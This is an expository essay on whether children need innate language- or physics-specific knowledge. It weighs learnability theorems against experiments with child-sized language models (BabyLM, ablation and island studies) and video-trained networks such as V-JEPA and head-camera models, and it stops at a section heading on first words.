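In *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi describe an ideal learner that looks for the shortest computer program that reproduces everything it has heard, and uses that program to predict what comes next. They assume only that some computable process, mixed with chance, produces the speech. Given enough speech, the learner can predict new input accurately, judge which sentences are grammatical and continue a conversation plausibly. This refutes the claim that learning from positive examples alone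 is impossible in principle.

Neither result shows that a child could do the same. Horning's learner must search through a number of grammars that grows exponentially with their complexity, and Horning found the search laborious even for small grammars. No computer could carry out Chater and Vitányi's procedure exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Both results also concern what happens as the data grow without limit, whereas a child learns from a few years of data. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge these last two limitations and present their work as a way to make the debate more precise.

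Accepting an approximately correct guess helps less predictably, because whether it makes a family of languages learnable depends on how the distance between languages is measured. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, proved a condition that any learnable family must meet under any such measure, with Gold's theorem as a special case.

A bigger change is to require the learner only to produce sentences. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only new, correct sentences. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) contrasts this positive result with Gold's. But the learner may use only a small part of the language, and children also learn which sentences to reject.

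### Why data alone never select a generalisation

These positive results still rely on a bias. Horning's learner needs a prior, and Chater and Vitányi's favors short programs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's classic example illustrates why some such preference is unavoidable. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

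Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which terms a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Horning makes a similar point about grammars, whose complexity depends on the notation and the purpose. A preference for simplicity is a real and useful bias, but it has to come from the learner.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that every learner is right half the time on yes-or-no cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible answers. Suppose a learner has seen some cases and must predict three more. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers. If the learner predicts "yes, yes, no", it gets all three right in one set, two right in three sets, one right in three sets and none right in one set. That makes 12 correct answers out of 24, and any other prediction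 would give the same total.

This average gives lawless worlds as much weight as orderly ones, so the theorem allows some learners to do better than others in our world. It implies that a learner that beats chance must have an inductive bias that suits its surroundings. Earlier learning can supply some of that bias, but that learning also needed a bias, so some bias must be present in the starting state. This supports minimal nativism, which both sides accept.

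The no-free-lunch theorems don't support domain-specific nativism, because they apply equally to every cognitive domain. Clark sets them aside for this reason. A general bias, such as a preference for short descriptions or for causes that stay the same over time, might help a learner with grammar, falling objects and faces alike.

Word learning shows how different the two questions are. Dupre discusses W. V. Quine's puzzle about a child who hears "cat" while looking at a particular cat. The word could mean that one animal, its colour, what it is doing, or countless other things. Experiments by Ellen Markman and others suggest that children assume a new word names a whole object and applies to others of its kind, and that each object has only one such name. A child who can already name the dog and the cat picks the unfamiliar animal when asked to bring "the lemur".

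Children clearly have biases, and Dupre thinks their early appearance is a strong reason to consider them innate. But a border collie called Rico made the same kind of inference about unfamiliar names as children do, so the bias towards one name per object is probably not specific to human language.

### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Empiricists have a theorem of their own that can seem to prove too much. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Let *g* be any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and let ε be any margin of error above zero. Then there is a network *N*, with one layer of units between input and output, such that:

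|N(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input *x* in the range

If a competence amounts to such a function, some network can approximate it to any required accuracy. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It sets no limit on how many units the network needs, and it involves no training data or learning rule, so it does not show that a general-purpose network could learn any competence.

A network can **represent** a function if some setting of its weights computes it, but it can **learn** the function only if training on the available data reaches such a setting. The universal approximation theorem applies to wrong generalisations as much as to right ones. For example, one network could turn statements into questions by moving the main auxiliary and another by moving the first auxiliary, and the two might agree on every sentence in the training text. A very flexible network can represent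 more wrong generalisations, so it depends more on its inductive bias to learn the right one.

A failure of representation is more informative, because a network cannot learn what it cannot represent. Take a single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, with inputs that are either 0 or 1. It cannot compute "one or the other, but not both". To output 1 when only one input is 1, whichever it is, the unit needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, it needs b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. This is a necessity result, but the learner lacks only an extra layer of units, which is useful for almost any subject.

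### What a theorem about children would need

To support a necessity claim about language in children, a theorem would have to assume the kind and amount of data that children actually get. It would also have to measure success by what children achieve and the age at which they achieve it, and show that every learner without innate language-specific structure falls short. Chater and Vitányi add a natural second step, which is to prove that the learner succeeds once it has the right innate information.

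Gold's theorem allows for data that no child encounters, and its standard for success is perfect learning, which children don't need to achieve. The no-free-lunch theorems average performance over all possible worlds, and universal approximation theorems do not address learning.

Making only one of Gold's assumptions more realistic can give less realistic results. Johnson shows that if Gold's learner had to finish by a fixed deadline, it could not reliably distinguish even two languages that share a single sentence, because whoever chose its input could repeat that sentence until time ran out. A model with a deadline also needs realistic assumptions about what people say.

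Clark and Lappin think computational complexity theory is more promising, because it covers the work a learner must do as well as the information it has. It might show that no learner could work out certain kinds of grammar in a reasonable time. They report that nearly all known efficient learning methods build their grammars from observable properties of the language, and they take this to favour learning driven mainly by data. This is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it doesn't rule out efficient methods that work differently and haven't yet been discovered.

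Such a theorem would also need a mathematical definition of a domain-general learner, and there is no agreed one. If the definition includes every computable procedure, it includes a learner that guesses English whatever it hears. That learner is right when the language is English, so nobody can prove that all domain-general learners fail on English. If the definition is narrower, a nativist has to show that it still covers every general-purpose way a child's brain might learn.

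## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

No theorem settles what a child could learn, so researchers have to train learners on realistic data to find out. The best-known language models are poor candidates because they are trained on far too much text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Even at the higher rate, a child would need well over a million years to match the tens of trillions of tokens used to train recent models.

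The success of a large language model is weak evidence about what children need, because its training data may contain thousands of examples of a construction that a child hears twice, or never. Researchers who want better evidence build much smaller models and limit their training data.

### The BabyLM challenge

The largest effort of this kind is BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about what a child has heard by early adolescence, or on at most 10 million, a low estimate of what a five-year-old has heard. The organisers want to find cheaper ways to train models and to identify the features that make human learning so efficient.

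The usual test of grammar is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The sentences have to match closely because probability depends on much besides grammar. For example, the model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because the words are rarer (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*).

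The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, is trained simultaneously to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Both 2025 winners reused its design but trained the model less on words that were easy to guess. Other teams ordered the text from simple to complex, since the language children hear becomes more complex as they grow, but this did not reliably help.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the winners of the first three contests with several related models. They found that models trained on child-like text generally fall short of human performance on tests of grammar, and that using child-like text instead of ordinary text had mixed effects. These results are averages over many rules, but the innateness debate concerns a few particular ones.

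### Removing the evidence

In many poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, the nativist claims that nobody could learn a certain rule without hearing a particular kind of sentence, and that children hardly ever hear that kind. An ablation experiment tests the first claim by training a network on text from which the researcher has deleted every such sentence.

In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald tested whether a network could learn the odd English pattern in "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural, without seeing examples of it. They deleted every example from a body of text with about as many words as a child hears and trained a network on the rest. The network still gave the pattern a higher probability than reordered versions such as "a five beautiful days", apparently because it had learned from more common related patterns such as "a few days". This refutes the claim that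 a learner has to hear the pattern itself to learn it. But the pattern is a quirk of English, and nativists base their case on other rules.

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four standard nativist examples. The first is the question rule. The second concerns reflexives, where "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not. The third concerns islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, so "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical. The fourth is the contraction "wanna". People say "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

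The experiment went as follows:

1. Yang and colleagues assembled collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, which span the estimates of what a child has heard by the age of five. About three quarters was transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles, and the rest was simple writing.
2. They deleted the sentences that would directly favour the right rule over its rival. For the question rule, an example is "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Such sentences made up about 0.2 per cent of the text, and the corresponding ones for reflexives about 0.07 per cent.
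3. They made a second version of each collection, equal in size, with these sentences put back at their natural rate.
4. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, three times on each version from different random weights. For comparison, they also trained a five-word model, which predicts each word from only the four before it.
5. They tested every model on 500 minimal pairs for each of nine sentence types.

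The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| | Transformer, 10 million words, direct examples deleted | Transformer, 50 million, deleted | Transformer, 50 million, kept | Transformer, 100 million, kept | Five-word model, 50 million, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
| Question rule | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 |
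| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 74.6 |

The reflexives provide the best evidence against a necessity claim. At 50 million words, the transformer did about as well without the direct examples as with them. The five-word model did worse than chance, so short word sequences do not explain the transformer's success. A network can therefore begin to learn where "herself" may go without being trained on the sentences that nativists thought crucial. However, the transformer's 65 per cent accuracy is far below that of children, who are close to adult accuracy by about six.

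Yang and colleagues conclude that networks can learn all four from surprisingly little text. The results for the question rule are too weak to support this, so they do not undermine Chomsky's most famous example. The score of 53.8 per cent was statistically distinguishable from guessing only because there were enough test pairs to detect a small difference. The five-word model, which cannot represent the rule, scored higher. At 100 million words, the transformer's score was indistinguishable from chance, whereas children apply the rule consistently by about four and a half.

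Putting the direct examples back made almost no difference to how well the models did on the question rule, perhaps because the examples were too rare to help. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger transformers in the experiment, scored 78.7 per cent after training on 40 gigabytes of text. The design can therefore do much better on the question rule when it has far more data than a child gets.

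Researchers have had clearer success with artificial text. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like sentences in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. The training text included sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table." When tested on the second kind, the networks preferred "is" to "are", although "cabinets" is the nearer noun. A general learner can therefore infer a structural rule from simple sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether it can do so from the untidy speech a child hears, and the results for the question rule are discouraging.

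### Islands and their exceptions

The most detailed dispute is about questions that begin with words such as "who" and "what". In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" is a filler for the gap after "with". A filler and a gap must occur together, so "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" is wrong because it has no gap, and "I know that you talked with yesterday" is wrong because it has no filler. Structures called islands restrict where the gap can be. Children respect some of these restrictions by about age three, although nobody tells them which questions are impossible.

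Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested several networks on such sentences in 2024. The networks predicted a gap after a filler, but less strongly inside an island. One had trained on only 90 million words of Wikipedia, roughly as many words as a child hears in eight years. Wilcox and his colleagues concluded that a learner with no bias towards language could acquire these restrictions from the data, and that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument therefore fails for them.

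Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that people who know about islands also know the exceptions. A gap inside an island can become acceptable if there is another gap elsewhere:

- **Parasitic gaps.** "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is wrong, but "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is possible, because "who" is also the person John is going to annoy by talking to them.
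- **Across-the-board gaps.** "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is wrong. If "you" is left out, both halves have a gap and the sentence is fine.

Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board gaps. They tested seven models, whose training data ranged from the equivalent of ten months of listening to more than 36,000 years. They measured each model's surprisal at the point where the good and bad sentences diverge:

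S(word) = −log P(word, given the words before it)

Less probable words have higher surprisal. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", a competent model should assign lower surprisal to "soon" than to "you", so the difference S(you) − S(soon) should be above zero.

GPT-3 passed this test on 40.9 per cent of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6 per cent of the across-the-board sets. No other model passed on more than 18.1 per cent of the first or 30.1 per cent of the second. Most models preferred the wrong sentence.

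The models may have learned the pattern but failed the first test because they generally assign "you" a high probability after "annoy". Lan and colleagues therefore added an easier test, which checks only whether a filler makes a gap relatively more likely. Suppose that after the sentence beginning with "who", a model gives "you" a probability of 1/8 and "soon" 1/64. With logarithms to base 2, the difference is 3 − 6 = −3, so the model fails the first test. If the probabilities are 1/4 and 1/256 after "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", which has no filler, the difference is 2 − 8 = −6. Since −3 is greater than −6, the model passes the easier test.

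Only GPT-3 and GPT-J, both trained on vastly more text than a child hears, did convincingly well on this. A transformer trained on Wikipedia did badly, particularly on parasitic gaps. It might have failed because of its own limitations or because Wikipedia contained too little evidence. To find out which, Lan and colleagues retrained it after adding 200 sentences with the relevant patterns, all structurally simpler than the test sentences.

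| | Wikipedia alone | With the added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, first test | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, easier test | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board gaps, first test | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board gaps, easier test | 56.7% | 97.2% |

This experiment reverses the usual ablation by adding direct evidence to the training text instead of removing it. The addition helped a great deal, which suggests that the original text contained too little evidence for this network. The result comes from a single training run, and a better general learner might find clues in ordinary text that this one missed. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their positive case for nativism tentative.

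Their criticism of Wilcox and his colleagues is stronger, because showing that the whole pattern is learnable requires a network that learns all of it. A newer, larger model that passed every test would not be enough, since it would have read far more words than a child hears.

Even if the text is too poor, it would follow only that children have some helpful bias. Lan and colleagues explicitly set aside whether that bias is specific to language, so linguistic nativism would still need a separate argument that it is.

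### Equal word counts, unequal training

A network trained on as many words as a child hears can still learn under very different conditions. Bowers (2025), in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (*Psychological Review*), argues that the learning environments and resources of networks and children differ so much that the networks' successes justify no conclusion about innate biases in children.

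Bazin and colleagues document several mismatches between how the models are trained and what a child hears. Most of the models they review go through their training text between three and ten times. Ten passes through 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, while a child hears each remark once. The BabyLM organisers at first allowed unlimited passes, arguing that people remember what they hear and can go on learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this assumption, which would require a child to store years of speech in considerable detail. The organisers have capped passes at ten since the third contest.

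The training text is also less child-like than the contest's name suggests. Speech to children made up only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's training text, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category was trained on none. Some training collections include short stories written by AI. Children do hear books read aloud and overhear adults, but researchers have not agreed on a realistic mixture.

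By Warstadt and Bowman's conditions, a mismatch matters only if it helps the network. Repetition probably helps, but lack of sight probably doesn't, and Yang and colleagues note that blind children acquire language without visual input. Written text can help or hinder depending on the rule, so Bowers's objection has to be checked rule by rule. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, transformers trained on 50 million words of Wikipedia scored 58.7 per cent on the question rule, while those trained on the child-like collection with the direct examples kept scored 54.1. On "wanna", a word that Wikipedia hardly contains, the scores were 51.4 and 75.2.

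In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks only on recorded conversations with children, about 9.6 million words in all, and the networks failed to learn the structural rule for forming questions. That total is near the bottom of the range for what a child has heard by age five, so more speech might have helped. In *Child-Directed Speech Facilitates Semantic Role Learning*, a network did learn from such speech to identify the roles of people and things in a sentence, such as who is acting on whom. The researchers grant that a study like theirs cannot disprove the need for innate mechanisms specific to language.

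Bowers also gives three arguments for innate biases. First, children who hear only a degraded language create a well-structured one, but networks do not. Second, humans learn languages less well after a critical period, and networks have no such period unless the modeller adds a suitable bias. Third, networks too easily learn languages with rules unlike those of human languages.

These differences are evidence that children and networks learn in different ways. They do not restore the claim that a rule is unlearnable, because an existence proof does not require the network to resemble a child in other respects. The critical period is also compatible with empiricism, since the brain might become generally less flexible as it matures. Children who improve on the language they hear are harder for an empiricist to explain, because the added structure must come from outside the input. But it could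 still come from a general preference for regular patterns.

### Matching what speakers know

Dupre objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a network could pass every test and still might lack a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Linguists choose between grammars partly by looking at how children develop, how languages resemble one another and how the brain responds to sentences. Networks are not trained on any of this evidence. If two grammars predict text equally well, nothing in the text leads the network to learn the one that people have.

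Minimal pairs make the problem worse, since people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative. Some evidence also suggests that networks reach their answers differently from people. Many linguists think that the question word in a long question moves in stages, stopping at the edge of each clause. People process such questions more easily when the sentence offers a suitable stopping place. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* reports that three GPT-style models showed no such benefit, although the paper does not claim that innateness is the only explanation.

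Researchers use probing and intervention to study a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They train a second model, called a probe, to read that activity. The probe may detect that the subject of a sentence is singular, but a network can carry information it never uses. Researchers therefore alter the activity until the probe classifies the subject as plural. If the network then favours "are" over "is", it was using that information to choose the verb. Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Mahowald used interventions to study fillers and gaps, and found that a network handles several English constructions that contain them with partly shared internal mechanisms. This would be surprising if the network had memorised each construction separately.

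Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn that an analysis tool that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there. They also doubt that anyone will find a textbook grammar laid out in a network, or in a brain. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands such a grammar, but it only partly answers Dupre's objection. Interventions can establish that a network uses grammatical structure, but researchers would still have to compare that structure with the structure in people's heads, which they know much less about. For the result to bear on children, the network must also have learned the structure from the amount of data a child gets.

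### The 2026 exchange

In 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a long article by Futrell and Mahowald in its usual format, with critical commentaries and a reply. The article argues that language models cannot replace linguistic theory but should change how linguists think about learning.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics" in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They argue that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, whereas a language model calculates probabilities for strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings. Children also start from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound patterns. The interventions support this answer because they reveal structure that a list of word sequences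 would not have.

Bolhuis and colleagues also object to the enormous amounts of data and electricity that the models need, and mention Google's order for six or seven small nuclear reactors. This objection is irrelevant to the research on children. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training one of the small models linguists use takes about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

A better argument concerns how children develop. Bolhuis and colleagues say that children pass through stages in which they use and understand structures absent from the adult speech around them, and that networks in training do nothing similar. If they are right, this is evidence about where children's grammar comes from, even if a network could learn the adult grammar perfectly. Futrell and Mahowald accept that networks may develop differently from children and regard the difference as something to study.

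Futrell and Mahowald say that language models are not evidence against innate biases, and that children's biases may even be specific to language. But they reject the idea that the biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute. An absolute bias rules out certain grammars, while a soft one only makes them less probable, as the prior does in Horning's model. Large networks generalise well, often better than more restricted ones, although researchers used to think that a learner flexible enough to memorise its data would generalise badly unless something restricted its options.

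This discovery about learning undermines the assumption that a child must start with a short list of possible grammars. It doesn't yet establish that soft, general biases are enough for a child to learn a grammar. The most impressive successes come from models trained on far more words than a child hears. When models get only as many words as a child does, the results range from encouraging for reflexives to poor for the question rule.

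In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) mainly dispute the claim that networks, like infants, have trouble learning languages with rules unlike those of human languages. They add that networks need many orders of magnitude more language than infants, and conclude that networks lack human biases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a network can be informative about language without sharing every human bias. On the amount of data, they caution against treating current models' limits as permanent, but agree that finding structures that can't be learned from a human-sized amount would be informative.

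Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that children learn most of the rules it covered from less data than networks need, although the tests for children and networks differ. If the gap persists in better-matched experiments, children must have some advantage that these networks lack. It could be an innate grammar, a more efficient general way of learning, or something in a child's experience that is missing from text.

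## Networks trained on video of everyday scenes

Long before they can talk, infants expect hidden objects to persist, so networks trained on text are little help in explaining how this expectation arises. Video is closer to what infants experience. Researchers have trained networks on internet videos and on recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by young children, then tested the networks on abilities that children show early, including expectations about objects, visual categories and the meanings of first words.

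### How V-JEPA learns

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a network from Meta called V-JEPA on videos in which objects vanish, jump from place to place or change shape. Many earlier video networks predicted pixels, which means guessing details that nobody could predict, such as the exact pattern of leaves in the wind. V-JEPA predicts a more abstract description of the scene:

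1. The program hides large blocks of a clip about three seconds long.
2. A network called the encoder converts the visible parts into lists of numbers, known as a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these numbers to predict the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answer.
5. The learning rule adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

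Because the encoder learns along with the predictor, it can drop unpredictable details and keep whatever helps prediction. The videos are unlabeled, and the network receives no definition of an object.

The test comes from infant research. In the 1985 experiment with the swinging screen, infants looked longer at the impossible scene. A network has no looking time, so researchers measure its prediction error and call that surprise:

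S = ‖p(f(past frames)) − g(future frames)‖₁

Here *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor and *g* is the slowly changing copy. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers. The network processes two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and passes if its average surprise is higher for the impossible one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The difference in surprise can be small. In one set of object-permanence videos, the average was about 0.57 for the impossible videos and 0.56 for the possible ones.

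### Scores by property

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of videos. IntPhys and GRASP are computer simulations, and InfLevel-lab shows real objects. The largest V-JEPA network scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. For a breakdown by property, they trained a somewhat smaller version five times on internet tutorials and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the properties on which training reliably helped:

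| Property | Test set | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Continuity (objects do not jump between places) | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
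| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training made no reliable difference for colour constancy, collisions or solidity (the principle that objects cannot pass through each other). It didn't help with gravity on InfLevel-lab either, but those videos require the network to remember an earlier clip, and V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time.

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models that accept video, which had to name the impossible video in each pair. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 suggests that predicting representations works better than predicting pixels, although the two networks also had different training data.

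### One week of video, two thousand times

V-JEPA's usual training data include about 15 years of tutorial video. Garrido and colleagues also trained a version on a random 0.1 per cent of the tutorials, or 128 hours. This version still scored above 70 per cent on every property they considered.

The 128 hours of video is much less than an infant sees. A baby awake for 12 hours a day, a high estimate for a young one, has about 1,800 hours of visual experience by five months. But Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through its 128 hours roughly 2,000 times. An infant sees each event once, though it may replay some of them in memory.

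The content of the training video matters as well as the amount. V-JEPA did best when trained on tutorials, such as cooking videos, and performed almost at chance when trained only on short clips of single actions, such as throwing something. In a tutorial, an adult has usually pointed the camera at the objects that matter. The small amount of video makes the result more convincing under Warstadt and Bowman's conditions, but the repetition and the helpful camerawork make it less convincing.

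### The challenge to core knowledge

The core knowledge hypothesis, which Spelke and others developed, holds that humans have specialised systems for subjects such as objects, number and space. Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics "does not require hardwired core knowledge".

V-JEPA is good evidence that a network can learn object permanence, continuity and shape constancy, at least as IntPhys measures them, without starting with anything specific to objects. In this it differs from the object-based model of Luis Piloto and colleagues. Untrained versions of V-JEPA score close to 50 per cent, which is chance. Its success also doesn't depend on a carefully chosen training task, since scores on IntPhys fell by only about five points when the program hid random patches instead of large blocks.

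The evidence is much weaker for solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos for the network to learn from, or that a learner may need to handle objects to understand how they interact. If handling is necessary, very young infants would also have trouble learning about solidity, which would support the nativist view.

The result has less bearing on whether core knowledge is innate in humans. Nativists also rely on how early infants show these expectations and on experiments with newly hatched chicks, and neither kind of evidence depends on object permanence being unlearnable. Garrido and colleagues describe core systems as "innate or early developing", and a system that infants learn in their first few months would be early developing.

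### What the surprise measure picks up

An object that jumps across the screen breaks a law of physics, but it also produces motion that hardly ever occurs in ordinary video. A network could respond to the odd motion without representing objects. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate the two explanations by flipping videos and running them backwards, which leaves the general statistics of motion intact. A mirror-image video is still physically possible, but an upside-down or backwards one usually isn't if it involves gravity or momentum.

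On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirror images, as expected if the network had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, where it had scored 98 per cent, surprise rose only for mirror images. This result is especially odd because V-JEPA's training includes random mirror images.

Hu and colleagues conclude that their results temper the claim that a learner can pick up physics just by watching. Their experiment is a better test of gravity and inertia than of object permanence, because an object vanishing behind a screen is impossible even when the video is upside down. But the IntPhys result suggests that, on the videos where V-JEPA scored best, its surprise reflects something other than physics.

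Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, found a similar problem in V-JEPA 2, a later version. They simulated a ball that fell towards either a solid platform or a hole, and either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on a platform and impossible over a hole, but the average error was higher for stopping than for falling in both cases. The error depended on the ball's path and not on whether anything was there to hold it up. This fits V-JEPA's poor scores on solidity and leaves open whether its successes on other properties have the same weakness.

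Critics have raised the same kind of doubt about infants, who might look longer at an event because it is visually unusual. The 1985 experiment partly controlled for this, because the impossible scene repeated a movement that had already bored the infants. If they had preferred new movements, they would have looked longer at the possible scene, in which the screen stopped early. A network test with a comparable control would be better evidence that the network had learned what infants know.

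### The same kind of network on a child's recordings

Garrido and colleagues suggested training networks on videos that resemble what infants see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, did so with SAYCam, 472 hours of video from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week. Their test, IntPhys2, is newer and harder, with moving cameras and changing light and shadows.

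| Model | Training video | IntPhys2 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, over 1.7 million hours | 52 |
| A pixel-predicting network | SAYCam | 53 |
| Garrido and colleagues' small-data V-JEPA | Tutorials, 128 hours | 54 |
| People | | 96 |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough for networks to learn intuitive physics. But the table doesn't show that video from a child's view is worse training material than tutorial videos, because IntPhys2 was too hard for all the networks. Even the one that scored over 70 per cent on the older test did little better than guessing on IntPhys2.

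Xu and Cai (2026) provide a better comparison in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. They trained a V-JEPA network on about 868 hours of head-camera video from BabyView, a newer collection, and tested it on the original IntPhys. When they measured error at the time or place of the impossible event, the network scored in the mid-50s per cent on IntPhys and near 50 per cent on another test set, Physical Concepts. In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, a network of similar size trained on tutorials scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys.

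Xu and Cai also found that much of the SAYCam network's apparent success on continuity in Physical Concepts came from errors outside the area where the violation occurred. The network scored about 80 per cent when they averaged its error over the whole picture, but only 54 per cent when they counted just that area.

However, the head-camera networks had far less training. The BabyView network processed about 2.7 million clips and the SAYCam network fewer than half a million, compared with some 276 million for the large V-JEPA network. Xu and Cai estimate that the SAYCam network trained on only about 260 hours of video in total, so it can't have gone through all 472 hours of recordings even once. The poor results may therefore reflect too little training rather than a lack of information in the recordings. Other designs may also make better use of such data, as *Zero-shot World Models Are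 Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) argues for a different type of model.

### Visual categories from one child's view

Networks trained on head-camera video have been more clearly successful at recognizing objects and places. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained separate networks on each SAYCam child's video. The most video, 194 hours, came from a boy known as S, recorded between the ages of 6 and 30 months. The most successful training method used no labels and trained the network to represent different views of the same image similarly.

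Orhan and Lake tested what the networks had learned by freezing the networks' weights and using their representations in nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and marking the outlines of things. They compared these networks with one trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. On average, the networks trained on a single child's video reached 65 to 70 per cent of the ImageNet network's performance, about the same as a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. An untrained network reached 19 per cent. Images of dogs, birds, vehicles and foods also tended to form separate groups in the representations of the network trained on video from S, although its training included no category labels.

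In most of the tasks, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled examples. The scores therefore show that the representations contain the information needed to tell categories apart, but not that the network sorts the world into categories as a child does.

The networks were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet network and worse at picking out the object. When Orhan and Lake trained a different kind of network to complete half-hidden pictures, it usually got the colour, texture and rough outline right but struggled with details such as a dog's legs. They suggest that an innate ability to separate objects from their surroundings may be unnecessary, but leave open whether a network could reach a human level without one. Their results support this caution, since the evidence on separating objects is mixed, even though learning to recognise many kinds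 of things clearly does not require built-in categories.

A camera on a child's head points where the child turns, so the child has already structured what the network receives, as Orhan and Lake acknowledge. If infants have an innate tendency to turn towards faces or moving objects, the recordings will reflect it, and a network without that tendency could succeed partly because the child had it.

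### First words

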